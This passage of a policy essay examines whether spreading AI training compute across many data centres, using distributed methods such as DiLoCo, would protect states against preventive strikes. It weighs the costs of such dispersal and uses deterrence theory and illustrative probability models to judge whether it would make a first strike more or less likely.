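DiLoCo treats Δ as the gradient for a single large "outer" update, which also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then continues from the updated model. This gives a much better model than averaging the copies. In the original tests, the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

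Later versions reduced the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while the chips keep computing. Other methods send only the largest changes, at lower numerical precision, and save the rest for the next round. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposed a system for training models of more than 100 billion parameters over slow links and reported a 357-fold gain in speed. The gain is so large mostly because conventional training is very slow over such links, and it does not mean that the system would be faster than a single data centre.

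In DiLoCo and its streaming version, every site still had to wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train continuously. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments of the model from whichever learners are ready, after a short grace period for slower ones. It combines the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back to replace each learner's own fragment. In most of the tests, the syncer needed only one learner to proceed. A learner that has been offline for a long time can fetch a current copy of the model from another learner and rejoin.

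With this method, a failure at one site no longer stops the others, which matters more for survivability than the savings in traffic. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which means a failure somewhere about every 26 seconds. Conventional training spent 58 per cent of the available time on useful work, even with software that automatically dropped failed chips, whereas training with eight learners spent 88 per cent. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent, the result for conventional training without that software.

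An attack would be harsher than these simulations, in which failures were random and the chips came back. Missiles destroy a site for good and may hit several at once. If one of eight equal learners were destroyed, the run should continue at about seven-eighths of its former speed. The syncer would be an obvious target, but it runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, so a state could afford to keep a spare elsewhere.

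Spreading a run this way also makes spying and covert sabotage easier. Every learner holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief has to break into only one of them. A saboteur at one site could also send corrupted updates that reach all the others.

### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over the public internet that the team called, in March, the largest yet. Up to twenty participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In each round they worked separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore calculating 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model of 10 billion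 parameters.

The finished model roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023. After further training as a chatbot, it followed instructions well but scored only 63.9 per cent on school mathematics, against 79.0 for K2-Chat, a comparable centrally trained model. The run used roughly 5 × 10²³ calculations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. It proved that the method works at a moderate scale, far below the scale that states fear.

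Anyone could join the run, so Lidin and colleagues also needed protection against bad participants. A program scored a sample of the updates by testing whether each one improved the model on small amounts of data, then used the scores to choose which to include. It also limited the weight of unusually large updates. A state that feared sabotage at one of its own sites could use the same checks. They would catch crude damage, but perhaps not a subtle change that left the model's average performance intact.

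Google's test was smaller but closer to what a state would do, because one owner controlled all the sites. Douillard reports that the company trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four separate regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training was more than twenty times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Data centres can often get such links from existing internet connections, without new fibre.

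Companies have trained larger models across sites joined by private links. In 2025 Nvidia tested training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as runs that used more than one data centre. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the first Gemini model did too, but Google did not make clear how many sites it used or how far apart they were. These runs show that the technique works for frontier models. They are weaker evidence that dispersed computing would survive an attack, since two data centres a few kilometres apart may share a substation and could be hit in the same raid.

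### How much efficiency a split run loses

Epoch AI uses experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues to estimate how much model quality is lost when DiLoCo spreads training over more sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, matching the quality of single-site training would take about twice as much compute with forty sites and about six times as much with 10,000.

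Google's results look better. Its Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks after decoupled training and 64.4 per cent after conventional training. Both findings could be right, because a large cut in compute often lowers benchmark scores only a little. The loss also shrinks as models grow. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś and colleagues note that such methods even outperformed conventional training in some settings.

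Until recently there was little evidence of how well models trained across many sites perform in use. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that most studies had compared how well the models predict text and had hardly looked at how they handle tasks after fine-tuning. The results for Covenant-72B and Gemma 4 provide some of the missing evidence. But Google's comparisons with conventional training stop at 9 billion parameters, so the claim that a frontier model would lose little performance is an extrapolation.

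Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models a much harder case, in which every site has no more than 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Two factors reduce the useful compute:

useful compute = raw compute × η × χ

Here η covers the losses from splitting the run, mainly from averaging many copies that have learned different things. The factor χ covers the loss from training a small model on more data than is efficient, which the developer has to do because small sites lack the memory for a large one. The table gives Rahman's cheapest configurations for four amounts of training compute. He counts this compute after the losses in η but before those in χ.

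| Training compute (calculations) | Sites | Single-site run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

At 10²⁵ calculations, a run split over many sites costs about three times as much as a centralised one, and the extra cost grows steeply for larger runs. The largest run in the table costs more than a hundred times as much as the smallest, but its model is only as good as one trained at a single site with about three times the compute.

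These results come from a simulator, and Rahman says that its extrapolations to larger scales are mostly pessimistic. Covenant-72B, for instance, compressed its updates nearly ten times as much as was first assumed in the simulator. Rahman chose tiny sites to test whether a developer could stay below a proposed threshold for registering computers. A state that disperses openly to survive missiles does not need such small sites. With a few dozen large data centres and good fibre, its losses should be far smaller than those in the table, perhaps only the few days in the plan for 23 sites.

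### Work that spreads easily

All these figures concern pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Rahman describes it as the hardest phase to distribute. Inference, or running the trained model, is much easier to distribute because one copy at one site can handle each request without communicating with other copies. A large model still needs a group of closely linked chips, but that group is tiny compared with a frontier training cluster. Cloud companies already run the same service in many regions, which is why most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf could resume operations elsewhere after the attacks of March 2026.

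Reinforcement learning falls in between. In this phase, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The chips spend most of their time producing attempts, which is a form of inference. The sites that do this can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest version to arrive over a slow connection. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way. It combined the output of more than 800 machines, and producing the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. The company went back to a centralised cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3, so distribution evidently has drawbacks even for reinforcement learning.

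The balance between these kinds of work affects how exposed a state is to a first strike. Epoch AI expects that a future 10-gigawatt cluster would use much of its capacity to produce synthetic training data and reinforcement-learning attempts, and only part for pre-training. If so, a growing share of AI development could move to scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Epoch AI also warns that a new technique could need faster communication again, and a state that had given up its big campuses would be at a disadvantage.

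After a strike on its largest campus, a state with dispersed inference could keep using its existing models, including in its armed forces, but it would have to delay its next model.

### Burying compute, moving it abroad or putting it in orbit

Hardening a data centre against attack would let a state keep its chips in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground takes three to five times as long as an ordinary build, which adds several years. Cooling is difficult at that scale, and a buried site is very hard to enlarge if the next model needs ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it, and rivals would have years to sabotage the site before it opened.

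Hendrycks and colleagues put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars but give no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of that is for burial. The 10-gigawatt plan above would cost about $240 billion even in ordinary buildings. An independent engineering study would be useful, because the estimate supports their view that states cannot escape the threat of sabotage. Time may be a greater obstacle than money, since today's chips will be several generations old by the time a state that starts digging now can fit out the site.

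Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put small data centres underground, in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Data centres can also be hardened without burying them deep. Blast-resistant concrete, spare cooling equipment and interceptors could do a lot against drones like those that hit the Gulf data centres, though they would not stop a great power's missiles.

Moving compute to an allied country puts it farther from one enemy but may put it closer to another, as Amazon's experience in the Gulf showed. An attacker would also have to strike the territory of a third state, which might deter China but did not deter Iran. The owner depends on a foreign government for electricity, permits and protection, and that government could seize the chips in a crisis. Stargate UAE is partly such an arrangement for the United States, though the motives were commercial and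 diplomatic. The UAE received access to advanced chips and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

Orbit is the most speculative choice. Satellites would get plenty of sunlight, but they can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a 1-gigawatt system would need more than a square kilometre of panels, even before allowing for the heat they absorb from the Sun. Satellites also follow predictable paths that anyone with a good radar can track, and the United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own in tests. A large number of small satellites would be hard to destroy completely, but they would have the same communication problem as small sites on the ground and would be hard to repair.

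### Power supply and fear of attack

Companies were linking data centres long before Iran's attacks. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites. Microsoft says it wants a network for training AI across distant regions and plans to include its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

The published reasons for splitting a training run over many sites are almost all about electricity. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, which few places can supply. In its plan for 23 sites, Epoch AI explains that American utilities are reluctant to invest in one enormous customer who might go bankrupt, and that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. Even the strongest American transmission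 lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI does not list the risk of attack among its reasons for splitting a run. It expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power, because one site is simpler to run and needs fewer permits. The developer Crusoe, for example, has said that it designed its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to allow growth to 10 gigawatts.

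An American company that disperses its sites to get enough electricity therefore gains some protection as a side effect. But it will choose places with spare electricity and good fibre, and may end up with several sites on one pipeline or in one corridor. It also has no commercial reason to pay for air defences or a duplicate network. If the electricity shortage eased, companies would return to bigger campuses and lose the protection.

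China has spread its data centres for economic reasons. In 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme that steers construction towards eight regional hubs. Some are in inland provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. The resulting sites are far from the coast and from one another. China probably faces less pressure than the United States to split a single training run, since it has direct-current lines of very high capacity. Epoch AI mentions lines of over 10 gigawatts in China, India and the European Union. A Chinese company could therefore build a campus that the American grid would struggle to supply. Dispersing that campus would be a military choice, with no saving in power to help justify the expense.

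The United Arab Emirates is reconsidering its plan to build 5 gigawatts of AI data centres on one campus in Abu Dhabi because of Iranian attacks. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, from September 2026, officials began a review soon after Iran first fired on the Gulf states. Four people familiar with the discussions said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering underground buildings, interceptors and jamming equipment against drones, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data.

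The change is limited because the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion, is likely to go ahead at its current site, with some protection against air attack. The site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. Iran has published a map that it says shows the site. Even if the other 4 gigawatts go elsewhere, a fifth of the planned capacity would be at a single place that Iran has already threatened.

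All of Reuters' sources spoke anonymously, and the agency could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. The report is good evidence that a government has seriously considered dispersal in response to attacks, but not yet that it will go ahead. It's also unclear how much the attacks have changed where data centers are built in the United States or China. Both are much larger and have less reason to fear Iranian drones, so the Emirati case may be weak evidence about them.

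### What stays concentrated

A state can spread its data centres and still depend on a few factories for the chips inside them. If an attack destroyed a tenth of its compute, the state would have to buy replacements from the same suppliers as everyone else, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

A state could spread its computing more easily if it could use old chips alongside new ones. In one test, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* combined two kinds of Google chip in one run. The slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest even before the team added further delays. When each exchange had to wait for every learner, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. The flexible method raised this to 100 per cent and produced a model that was about as good. A state under export controls, such as China, would value being able to mix chips more than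 most, although mixing chips from rival manufacturers is likely to be harder than mixing Google's own.

Data centres that are far apart can still lose power together if they share a regional grid. Most of Spain lost power in the blackout of April 2025. Backup generators help until their fuel runs out. Epoch AI's 23 sites would be spread over several grid regions, which reduces the danger, but all of them would be next to gas plants, and some would presumably depend on the same pipelines. An attacker might find it easier to hit a compressor station on one of those pipelines than a data centre.

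The fibre network is another weak point. Engineers usually bury cable along major highways, so its route is easy to guess, and nobody can guard thousands of kilometres of it. If the cable forms a ring, traffic can go the other way around after one cut, but a second cut splits the sites into two disconnected groups. Sites that exchange results every few minutes can tolerate a brief interruption or switch to a slower public connection, but sites that exchange them every 5 seconds can do neither.

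Dispersed sites can still share parts that are easy to overlook. The participants in Covenant-72B shared no data centre, but they all exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service. Google's decoupled method keeps hardware failures at one site from affecting the rest, but a single system called Pathways coordinates all the workers. A state could run different software at different sites to reduce the risk that one cyberattack stops them all, but its engineers would then have to maintain several versions of a system that is already difficult to run.

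Those engineers may be the hardest part to disperse. Few people know how to manage a frontier training run, and most of them work in a handful of offices. A state could train more staff and place them near its data centres, but Epoch AI lists the local supply of skilled workers as one difficulty of building at many sites.

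## Whether dispersal removes the reason to strike first

A state that attacks a rival's data centres to stop an AI project gains little if the project carries on afterwards. Two RAND strategy proposals, Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, start from this idea.

### The case for compute that survives

Mueller's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how a state could avert an attack on its AI development by protecting it, threatening to retaliate or reassuring the rival. Protection deters by what strategists call denial, meaning that the attacker holds back because the attack would probably fail. A threat to retaliate may be a bluff, but computing spread across forty data centres is harder to destroy whether or not its owner is willing to fight, so the rival doesn't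 have to believe a promise. The drawback is that the owner pays for most of the protection in advance.

Mueller argues that denial deters only if attacking costs something, because a nearly free attack is worth trying even when it will almost certainly fail. Missile raids are expensive, but some attacks on an AI project, such as hacking, cost very little.

The case for dispersal also draws on the Cold War. Mazarr holds that guaranteed retaliation kept the nuclear peace by deterring both sides from striking first. Both explored weapons and doctrines that might have let them escape retaliation, but he thinks their political leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. In his view, MAIM reverses this logic because it relies on a standing threat to attack first for stability.

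Survivability can't have been the only thing holding leaders back during the Cold War, because the American bombers that Wohlstetter and Hoffman studied in the 1950s were badly exposed and no war followed. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests another restraint. He thinks a leader would rarely see enough advantage in a nuclear first strike to accept the risks and consequences. If leaders feel the same reluctance about attacking data centres, dispersal adds to a restraint that already exists.

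Resilient Equilibrium also relies on a forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with each advance taking years to turn into military or economic strength. No single moment would then allow one state to impose its will, so a rival could safely wait. He reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, neither government has much motive for a first strike at present, and dispersal protects against the possibility that one of them changes its mind.

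Frelinger and Mueller, who make the other proposal, worry mainly about such a change of mind. In RAND's interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller warns against treating the competition as a race whose winner will inevitably dominate the world. Frelinger adds that countries behave unpredictably when they act on expectations about a technology that doesn't exist yet. They therefore combine resilience with developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A state that can cope with a rival's success has less need to prevent it, so these countermeasures may do as much for stability as protecting the data centres.

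Mazarr also wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI development. Washington could write the promise into its doctrine and make its posture more transparent. It could also show restraint in using its new capabilities and cooperate with China against dangers both sides fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and he regards the pledge as a base for other measures.

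India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. A pledge not to attack data centres could likewise protect only the sites each side had declared, so it suits open dispersal much better than secret dispersal. It would also do little in a war over Taiwan.

### What dispersal does to the attacker's chances

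An illustration with invented numbers shows how much protection extra sites can give. Suppose all sites are the same size, and the attacker needs to leave the rival with fewer than a quarter of them. If the rival has four sites, and the attack destroys each with probability 0.9, the attacker must destroy all four:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If the rival has forty sites, the attacker has to spread its weapons more thinly. Say that each site is now destroyed with probability 0.6. The attacker needs fewer than ten to survive, and if the fate of each site is independent of the others, the chance of this is

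Σ C(40, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.02

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose the k surviving sites. On average, sixteen of the forty sites would survive, and the actual number would rarely be far from that. An attacker could realistically hope to do much better than average against four sites, but not against forty.

The same regularity can work against the defender. Suppose a single missile has a 0.6 chance of destroying a site, and the attacker buys forty more and fires two at each site. The chance of destroying a given site rises to 0.84, the average number of survivors falls to about six, and the attacker succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Dispersal therefore protects very well against attacks up to a certain size, but very little against larger ones.

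The result also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker that only wants to delay a project may be satisfied with destroying more than half the sites, and having forty sites instead of four does little to prevent that.

| Case | Chance that fewer than a quarter of sites survive | Chance that fewer than half survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sites, each destroyed with probability 0.9 | 66% | 95% |
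| 40 sites, each destroyed with probability 0.6 | 2% | 87% |
| The same 40 sites, with a 10% chance that a shared fault disables all of them | 11% | 88% |
| 40 sites, each destroyed with probability 0.84 | 90% | over 99% |

The third case drops the assumption of independence. If the attacker has a probability q of disabling every site at once, for instance through management software that they all run, its overall chance of success is

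q + (1 − q) × 0.02

With q at 10 per cent this comes to about 11 per cent, and the owner could build thousands more sites without getting it below 10 per cent. Shared power supplies have a similar effect. If the forty sites draw on four regional supplies, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of knocking out each one, it has a 13 per cent chance of cutting power to every site by attacking only four targets. The sites would work again once engineers restored the power, so the loss would be smaller than if all forty were destroyed, but the outage might last long enough to matter in a war.

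An attacker would still find it hard to rely on a shared weakness, because the owner may have repaired it since the attacker's spies found it, and testing it could reveal the planned attack. Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects cyber penetration to weaken every state's confidence in complex operations, because no commander can be sure that his own systems are sound. He thinks this could make peace slightly more likely if both sides were about equally vulnerable. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about q, so an owner benefits from keeping its systems varied and letting rivals know it.

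Dispersal also forces a rival to make a larger and more obvious attack. Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues suggests that American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter large attacks on the country's AI industry, but that smaller or more ambiguous attacks could stay below the level that would draw a nuclear response. Nobody knows where that level is. A drone attack on one campus might fall below it, but a missile raid on forty sites across the country almost certainly would not, and the attacker could not disguise or deny it. Dispersal therefore makes retaliation by American forces more believable.

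The location of the sites also affects how likely a first strike is. The remote sites that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend would make an attack easier to order. Mueller notes that a state can instead make its threats more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to lead to escalation. Companies looking for spare electricity and good fibre may put some of their sites near towns anyway. Any deterrence gained this way would put the people living there at risk.

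### The fear of being hit first

A state may attack to stop a project it fears, but it may also attack because it expects to be attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling called this second motive the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling asked whether a modest temptation to strike first could grow into a real motive for attack as each side anticipates the other's reasoning.

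Protecting forces reduces this fear, as another calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first, but only 40 if it struck first itself, because the rival's retaliation would be weaker. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability q, its average loss from waiting is 100q, so it should attack when q exceeds 40 per cent. Now suppose it protects its forces well enough to lose only 50 if the rival struck first. It should then wait unless q exceeds 80 per cent. The rival can work this out too, so it has less reason to fear an attack, which lowers q.

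Fearon thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to result from reciprocal fear in an intense crisis, or at the start of a war, than from a plan made in calm conditions. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he sees little that states can do about this fear except make their second-strike forces more robust.

Data centres fit Schelling's story less well than bombers do. If the householder shoots first, the burglar can't shoot back, but a state that destroys its rival's data centres leaves the rival's missiles intact, so it hasn't protected its own compute. It could fire at the missiles instead, but that would be an attempt to disarm a nuclear power. A state that waits can still hit back, because its own missiles don't depend on the data centres. The pressure to strike first should therefore be fairly weak even when compute is concentrated, which leaves less of it for dispersal to remove.

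The exception is an attack that AI systems would carry out themselves, such as a cyber campaign run from the rival's data centres. The compute is then part of the weapon, so destroying it first would protect the intended victim. As armed forces come to depend more on AI, the exception will cover more cases, and a state whose compute could survive a first strike would have less reason to panic. But dispersal doesn't remove the attacker's own reason to strike early. Hackers who have spent months gaining access to a rival's network may lose it when the rival goes on alert, so in a crisis they have to use it before that happens.

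### Why MAIM's authors want data centres to stay exposed

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the exposure of data centres restrains states from bidding for dominance. They compare fortifying data centres to building missile defences. In the 1960s both superpowers worked on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which would shoot down incoming warheads. Such a defence would let many warheads through in a full-scale attack, but it might stop the few missiles that a victim could still launch after a first strike, and so tempt its owner to strike first. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two small ABM sites, which kept both vulnerable.

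Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to reach formal understandings not to fortify their data centres, because even rumours of fortification could frighten a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that if a state ignores demands for transparency, disregards early sabotage and hardens its project, other states would have ample proof of its belligerence and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". These arguments are about fortification and hardening. Applying them to dispersal, which also makes sabotage harder, is a natural inference.

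The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is an awkward precedent for a ban on dispersal. It prevented each side from defending its whole territory but left both free to protect their retaliatory weapons. Both kept hardening their missile silos and putting missiles on submarines, and the treaty even allowed each to defend one field of silos with interceptors. Most strategists thought that the combination of exposed cities and protected missiles made a first strike pointless. By that logic, whether states should ban dispersal depends on whether data centres are more like cities or silos. Under MAIM, they are like cities, valuable things that each side holds hostage, while Mazarr treats them as silos. The comparison can't settle the question, because a data centre is both something its owner would hate to lose and the place where its owner builds the AI its rival fears.

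The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states, against which a treaty with Moscow gave no protection. A ban on fortifying data centres would face the same problem from the start, because sites in the Gulf need protection against Iran. An agreement could permit defences that stop drones but not a great power's missiles. Dispersal is harder to limit in this way, because spreading computing across forty sites hinders every attacker.

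Dispersal is also weak evidence of a state's intentions. American companies split their training runs across sites mostly to get enough electricity, so a Chinese analyst who read every new site as a sign of aggression would usually be wrong.

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller doubts that a state could easily choose to stay vulnerable. He writes that keeping American AI exposed on purpose would be physically difficult because the industry is so large and already has a lot of redundancy, and politically difficult because private firms own most of it. He adds that the superpowers became vulnerable to nuclear attack mostly because the laws of physics make missile defence hard, and that the United States never liked being held hostage. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it can do enough damage to punish misbehaviour, which is far easier with a few nuclear warheads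 than by disrupting a few training runs.

He still thinks vulnerability has some value as reassurance, and he sees that a state cannot maximise both reassurance and deterrence. Each site it adds to deter an attack reduces the leverage that might have reassured the other side. A government that expects its rival to bid for dominance would rather keep its leverage over that rival, even if its own data centres stay exposed too.

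### What a surviving data centre does

Computing that survives a strike lets a project continue but can't punish the attacker, which is the weakest point in the analogy between dispersed computing and a secure nuclear force.

A state has little to fear from a rival's surviving missiles unless it attacks, so two states can both have secure missiles and both feel safer. But a rival's AI project threatens a state whether or not that state attacks. If Chinese leaders believe that an American project will let the United States dominate them, holding back won't ease that fear. Dispersing the project makes a strike less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce their reason to want one.

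Mueller thinks this is less of a problem than it might seem. Most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war, and many pose little or no threat. This is clearly true of backup generators and spare transformers. It is also true of extra sites if they hold chips the state would have bought anyway. But buildings that are harmless today won't reassure a rival that fears what the project will produce in two years.

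A state that can no longer hope to stop a project by hitting data centres may also look for other targets. Mueller lists chip foundries, power stations, AI researchers and even investors as possible targets, and warns that a defence that leaves some weak points open may be worth little, because the attacker can choose those. Hendrycks and Khoja think a weak AI power with no hope of sabotage might even start a preventive war, and dispersal could take that hope away. Dispersal might therefore prevent limited attacks on data centres but make a wider conflict somewhat more likely. Most states that gave up on sabotage, though, would surely spend more on their own AI, or negotiate, before they went to war.

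Retaliation in kind cannot replace the missing threat. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, since its own is worth less. To deter such a rival, the leader would need to threaten something the rival values more than data centres.

The analogy works better when the two sides are roughly equal. If both have survivable compute and neither expects to fall far behind, neither has much to gain from a strike, which would not take the other out of the competition for long. Mazarr includes continued investment in AI as a separate part of Resilient Equilibrium so that the United States never feels the kind of fear that leads to desperate acts. China would need the same assurance. When one side has a large and growing lead, protecting its compute removes the other side's easiest way to stop it but does not reduce the other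 side's fear.

### The window before dispersal is complete

Dispersal takes years, and a rival may notice it long before it is finished. The rival would then know that an attack would probably work now but probably fail once dispersal is complete.

Scholars of preventive war regard this as a dangerous position. Fearon described it as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state whose power is growing can't bind itself not to exploit that power later, so a state in relative decline may fight now even though a bargain would serve both states better. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger is greatest when the shift in power is large and fast compared with the costs of fighting. Dispersal is unusual because it can end the chance of a successful first strike by making the targets harder to destroy, without making the rival's AI stronger.

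Fear of losing the chance to act has sometimes led states to attack, but it does not compel them to. Mueller cites Japan, which entered a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise. The United States did not attack, and some fifteen years later it let China build a bomb too.

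A last set of invented numbers shows why dispersal could make a patient rival hurry. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a project will turn out to be dangerous, and that if it does, a successful strike would avert a loss of 100. A strike costs the attacker 20 whatever happens, and works with probability 0.66, the figure for four sites. If the attacker strikes now, before it knows whether the project is dangerous, it can expect

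0.66 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 13

If it waits until it knows, it can spare itself the cost of striking a harmless project. If the chance of success stays at 0.66, waiting is worth

0.5 × (0.66 × 100 − 20) = 23

The attacker should therefore wait. Half the time it will learn that the project is harmless, and no attack will happen.

If the rival starts moving to forty sites, a strike would have only a 0.02 probability of working by the time the attacker learns whether the project is dangerous. Even against a dangerous project, a strike would then be worth 0.02 × 100 − 20 = −18. The attacker would not launch it, so waiting is worth 0. Striking at once is still worth 13, so the attacker, who previously had reason to wait, now has reason to strike immediately, even though the rival moved only to protect itself.

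The result depends on the attacker expecting to lose fairly little by striking. The figure of 20 for that loss has to include the risk of nuclear war, and a leader who put the loss above 33 would not strike even if the window were about to close. Most critics of MAIM would put it far higher for an open attack by China or the United States on the other. The closing window is dangerous mainly when a leader was already close to attacking or has a way to attack with a smaller expected loss.

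Mueller's condition implies that low-cost attacks remain a problem after dispersal is complete. If an attack has a 0.02 chance of success and the attacker does not know whether the project is dangerous, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. That is far too little to justify a missile raid costing 20, but enough to justify repeated hacking attempts costing 0.1 each. Completed dispersal should therefore end raids but leave continual attempts at sabotage.

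### Slow, announced and simultaneous dispersal

In this example, striking at once is no longer the best choice if any one of the numbers changes enough while the others stay the same.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Striking at once stops being the best choice if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a later strike works | 0.02 | above 0.46 |
| Cost of a strike | 20 | above 33 |
| Probability that the project is dangerous | 0.5 | below 0.30 |
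| Loss that a successful strike would avert | 100 | below 61 |

Dispersing compute slowly keeps a later strike feasible for longer. The attacker may then learn whether the project is dangerous while a strike would still have more than a 46 per cent chance of success, in which case it does better to wait. This follows Powell's point about fast shifts in power. The effect depends on how fast dispersal goes compared with how fast the attacker learns. If the attacker expects to learn nothing until the last site is finished, it has as much reason to strike at the start of a ten-year programme as at the start of a two-year one.

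An owner that disperses its compute slowly leaves it exposed for longer, including to attacks in wars unrelated to superintelligence, and a rival that discovers a dangerous project still has time to strike it. Kreps argues in her own contribution to Kreps and colleagues that the main source of danger in the race is a long period of uncertainty about how far rivals have got. If she is right, dispersing slowly could do harm as well as good.

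An owner could instead try to finish dispersing before its rival can react. This might work for a modest move of existing chips into existing buildings, but large data centres take years to build and need substations that are easy to see. Secrecy would remove the rival's temptation to strike only until the programme was discovered. A rival that discovered it half-finished would see that it was running out of time to strike and would have a new reason to suspect the project.

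Announcing the programme could make matters worse if the owner did nothing else. In the example, the attacker strikes because it expects a later attack to fail, and a public timetable would confirm that expectation. An announcement helps when it comes with evidence about the project. If inspections or open accounts of the research persuaded the attacker that the probability of danger was 0.25 instead of 0.5, striking at once would be worth −3.5, and the attacker would wait even though it expected a later attack to fail. Reassurance is most useful before construction begins, so that is when the owner has most reason to offer the transparency that Mazarr wants.

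His no-attack pledge would be most useful in the same period, when it would also be hardest to keep. In this example, it would hold only if the attacker would lose at least another 13 in trust, trade or allies by breaking it. Breaking a bare promise is unlikely to lead to a loss that large, but breaking one that other agreements depended on might.

If both sides dispersed at the same time, neither would remain exposed while its rival became safe. Each would also be more confident that its own AI programme would survive, and so might expect to lose less if the other's project succeeded. If this brought the expected loss below 61, neither would be tempted to strike immediately. The work on countering AI-enabled weapons in AGI Rideout should also lower the expected loss.

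If both states dispersed their computing at the same time, each would have a closing window in which to strike the other's. Each government would know that the other was tempted to strike first, which is the condition Schelling feared, although the missiles on both sides should keep that fear weaker than it was with bombers. Dispersing in small matched steps, and pausing after each until both sides had confirmed it, would limit how much either could lose at any moment. The two governments would have trouble keeping to such a timetable, because American companies decide where most American data centres go.

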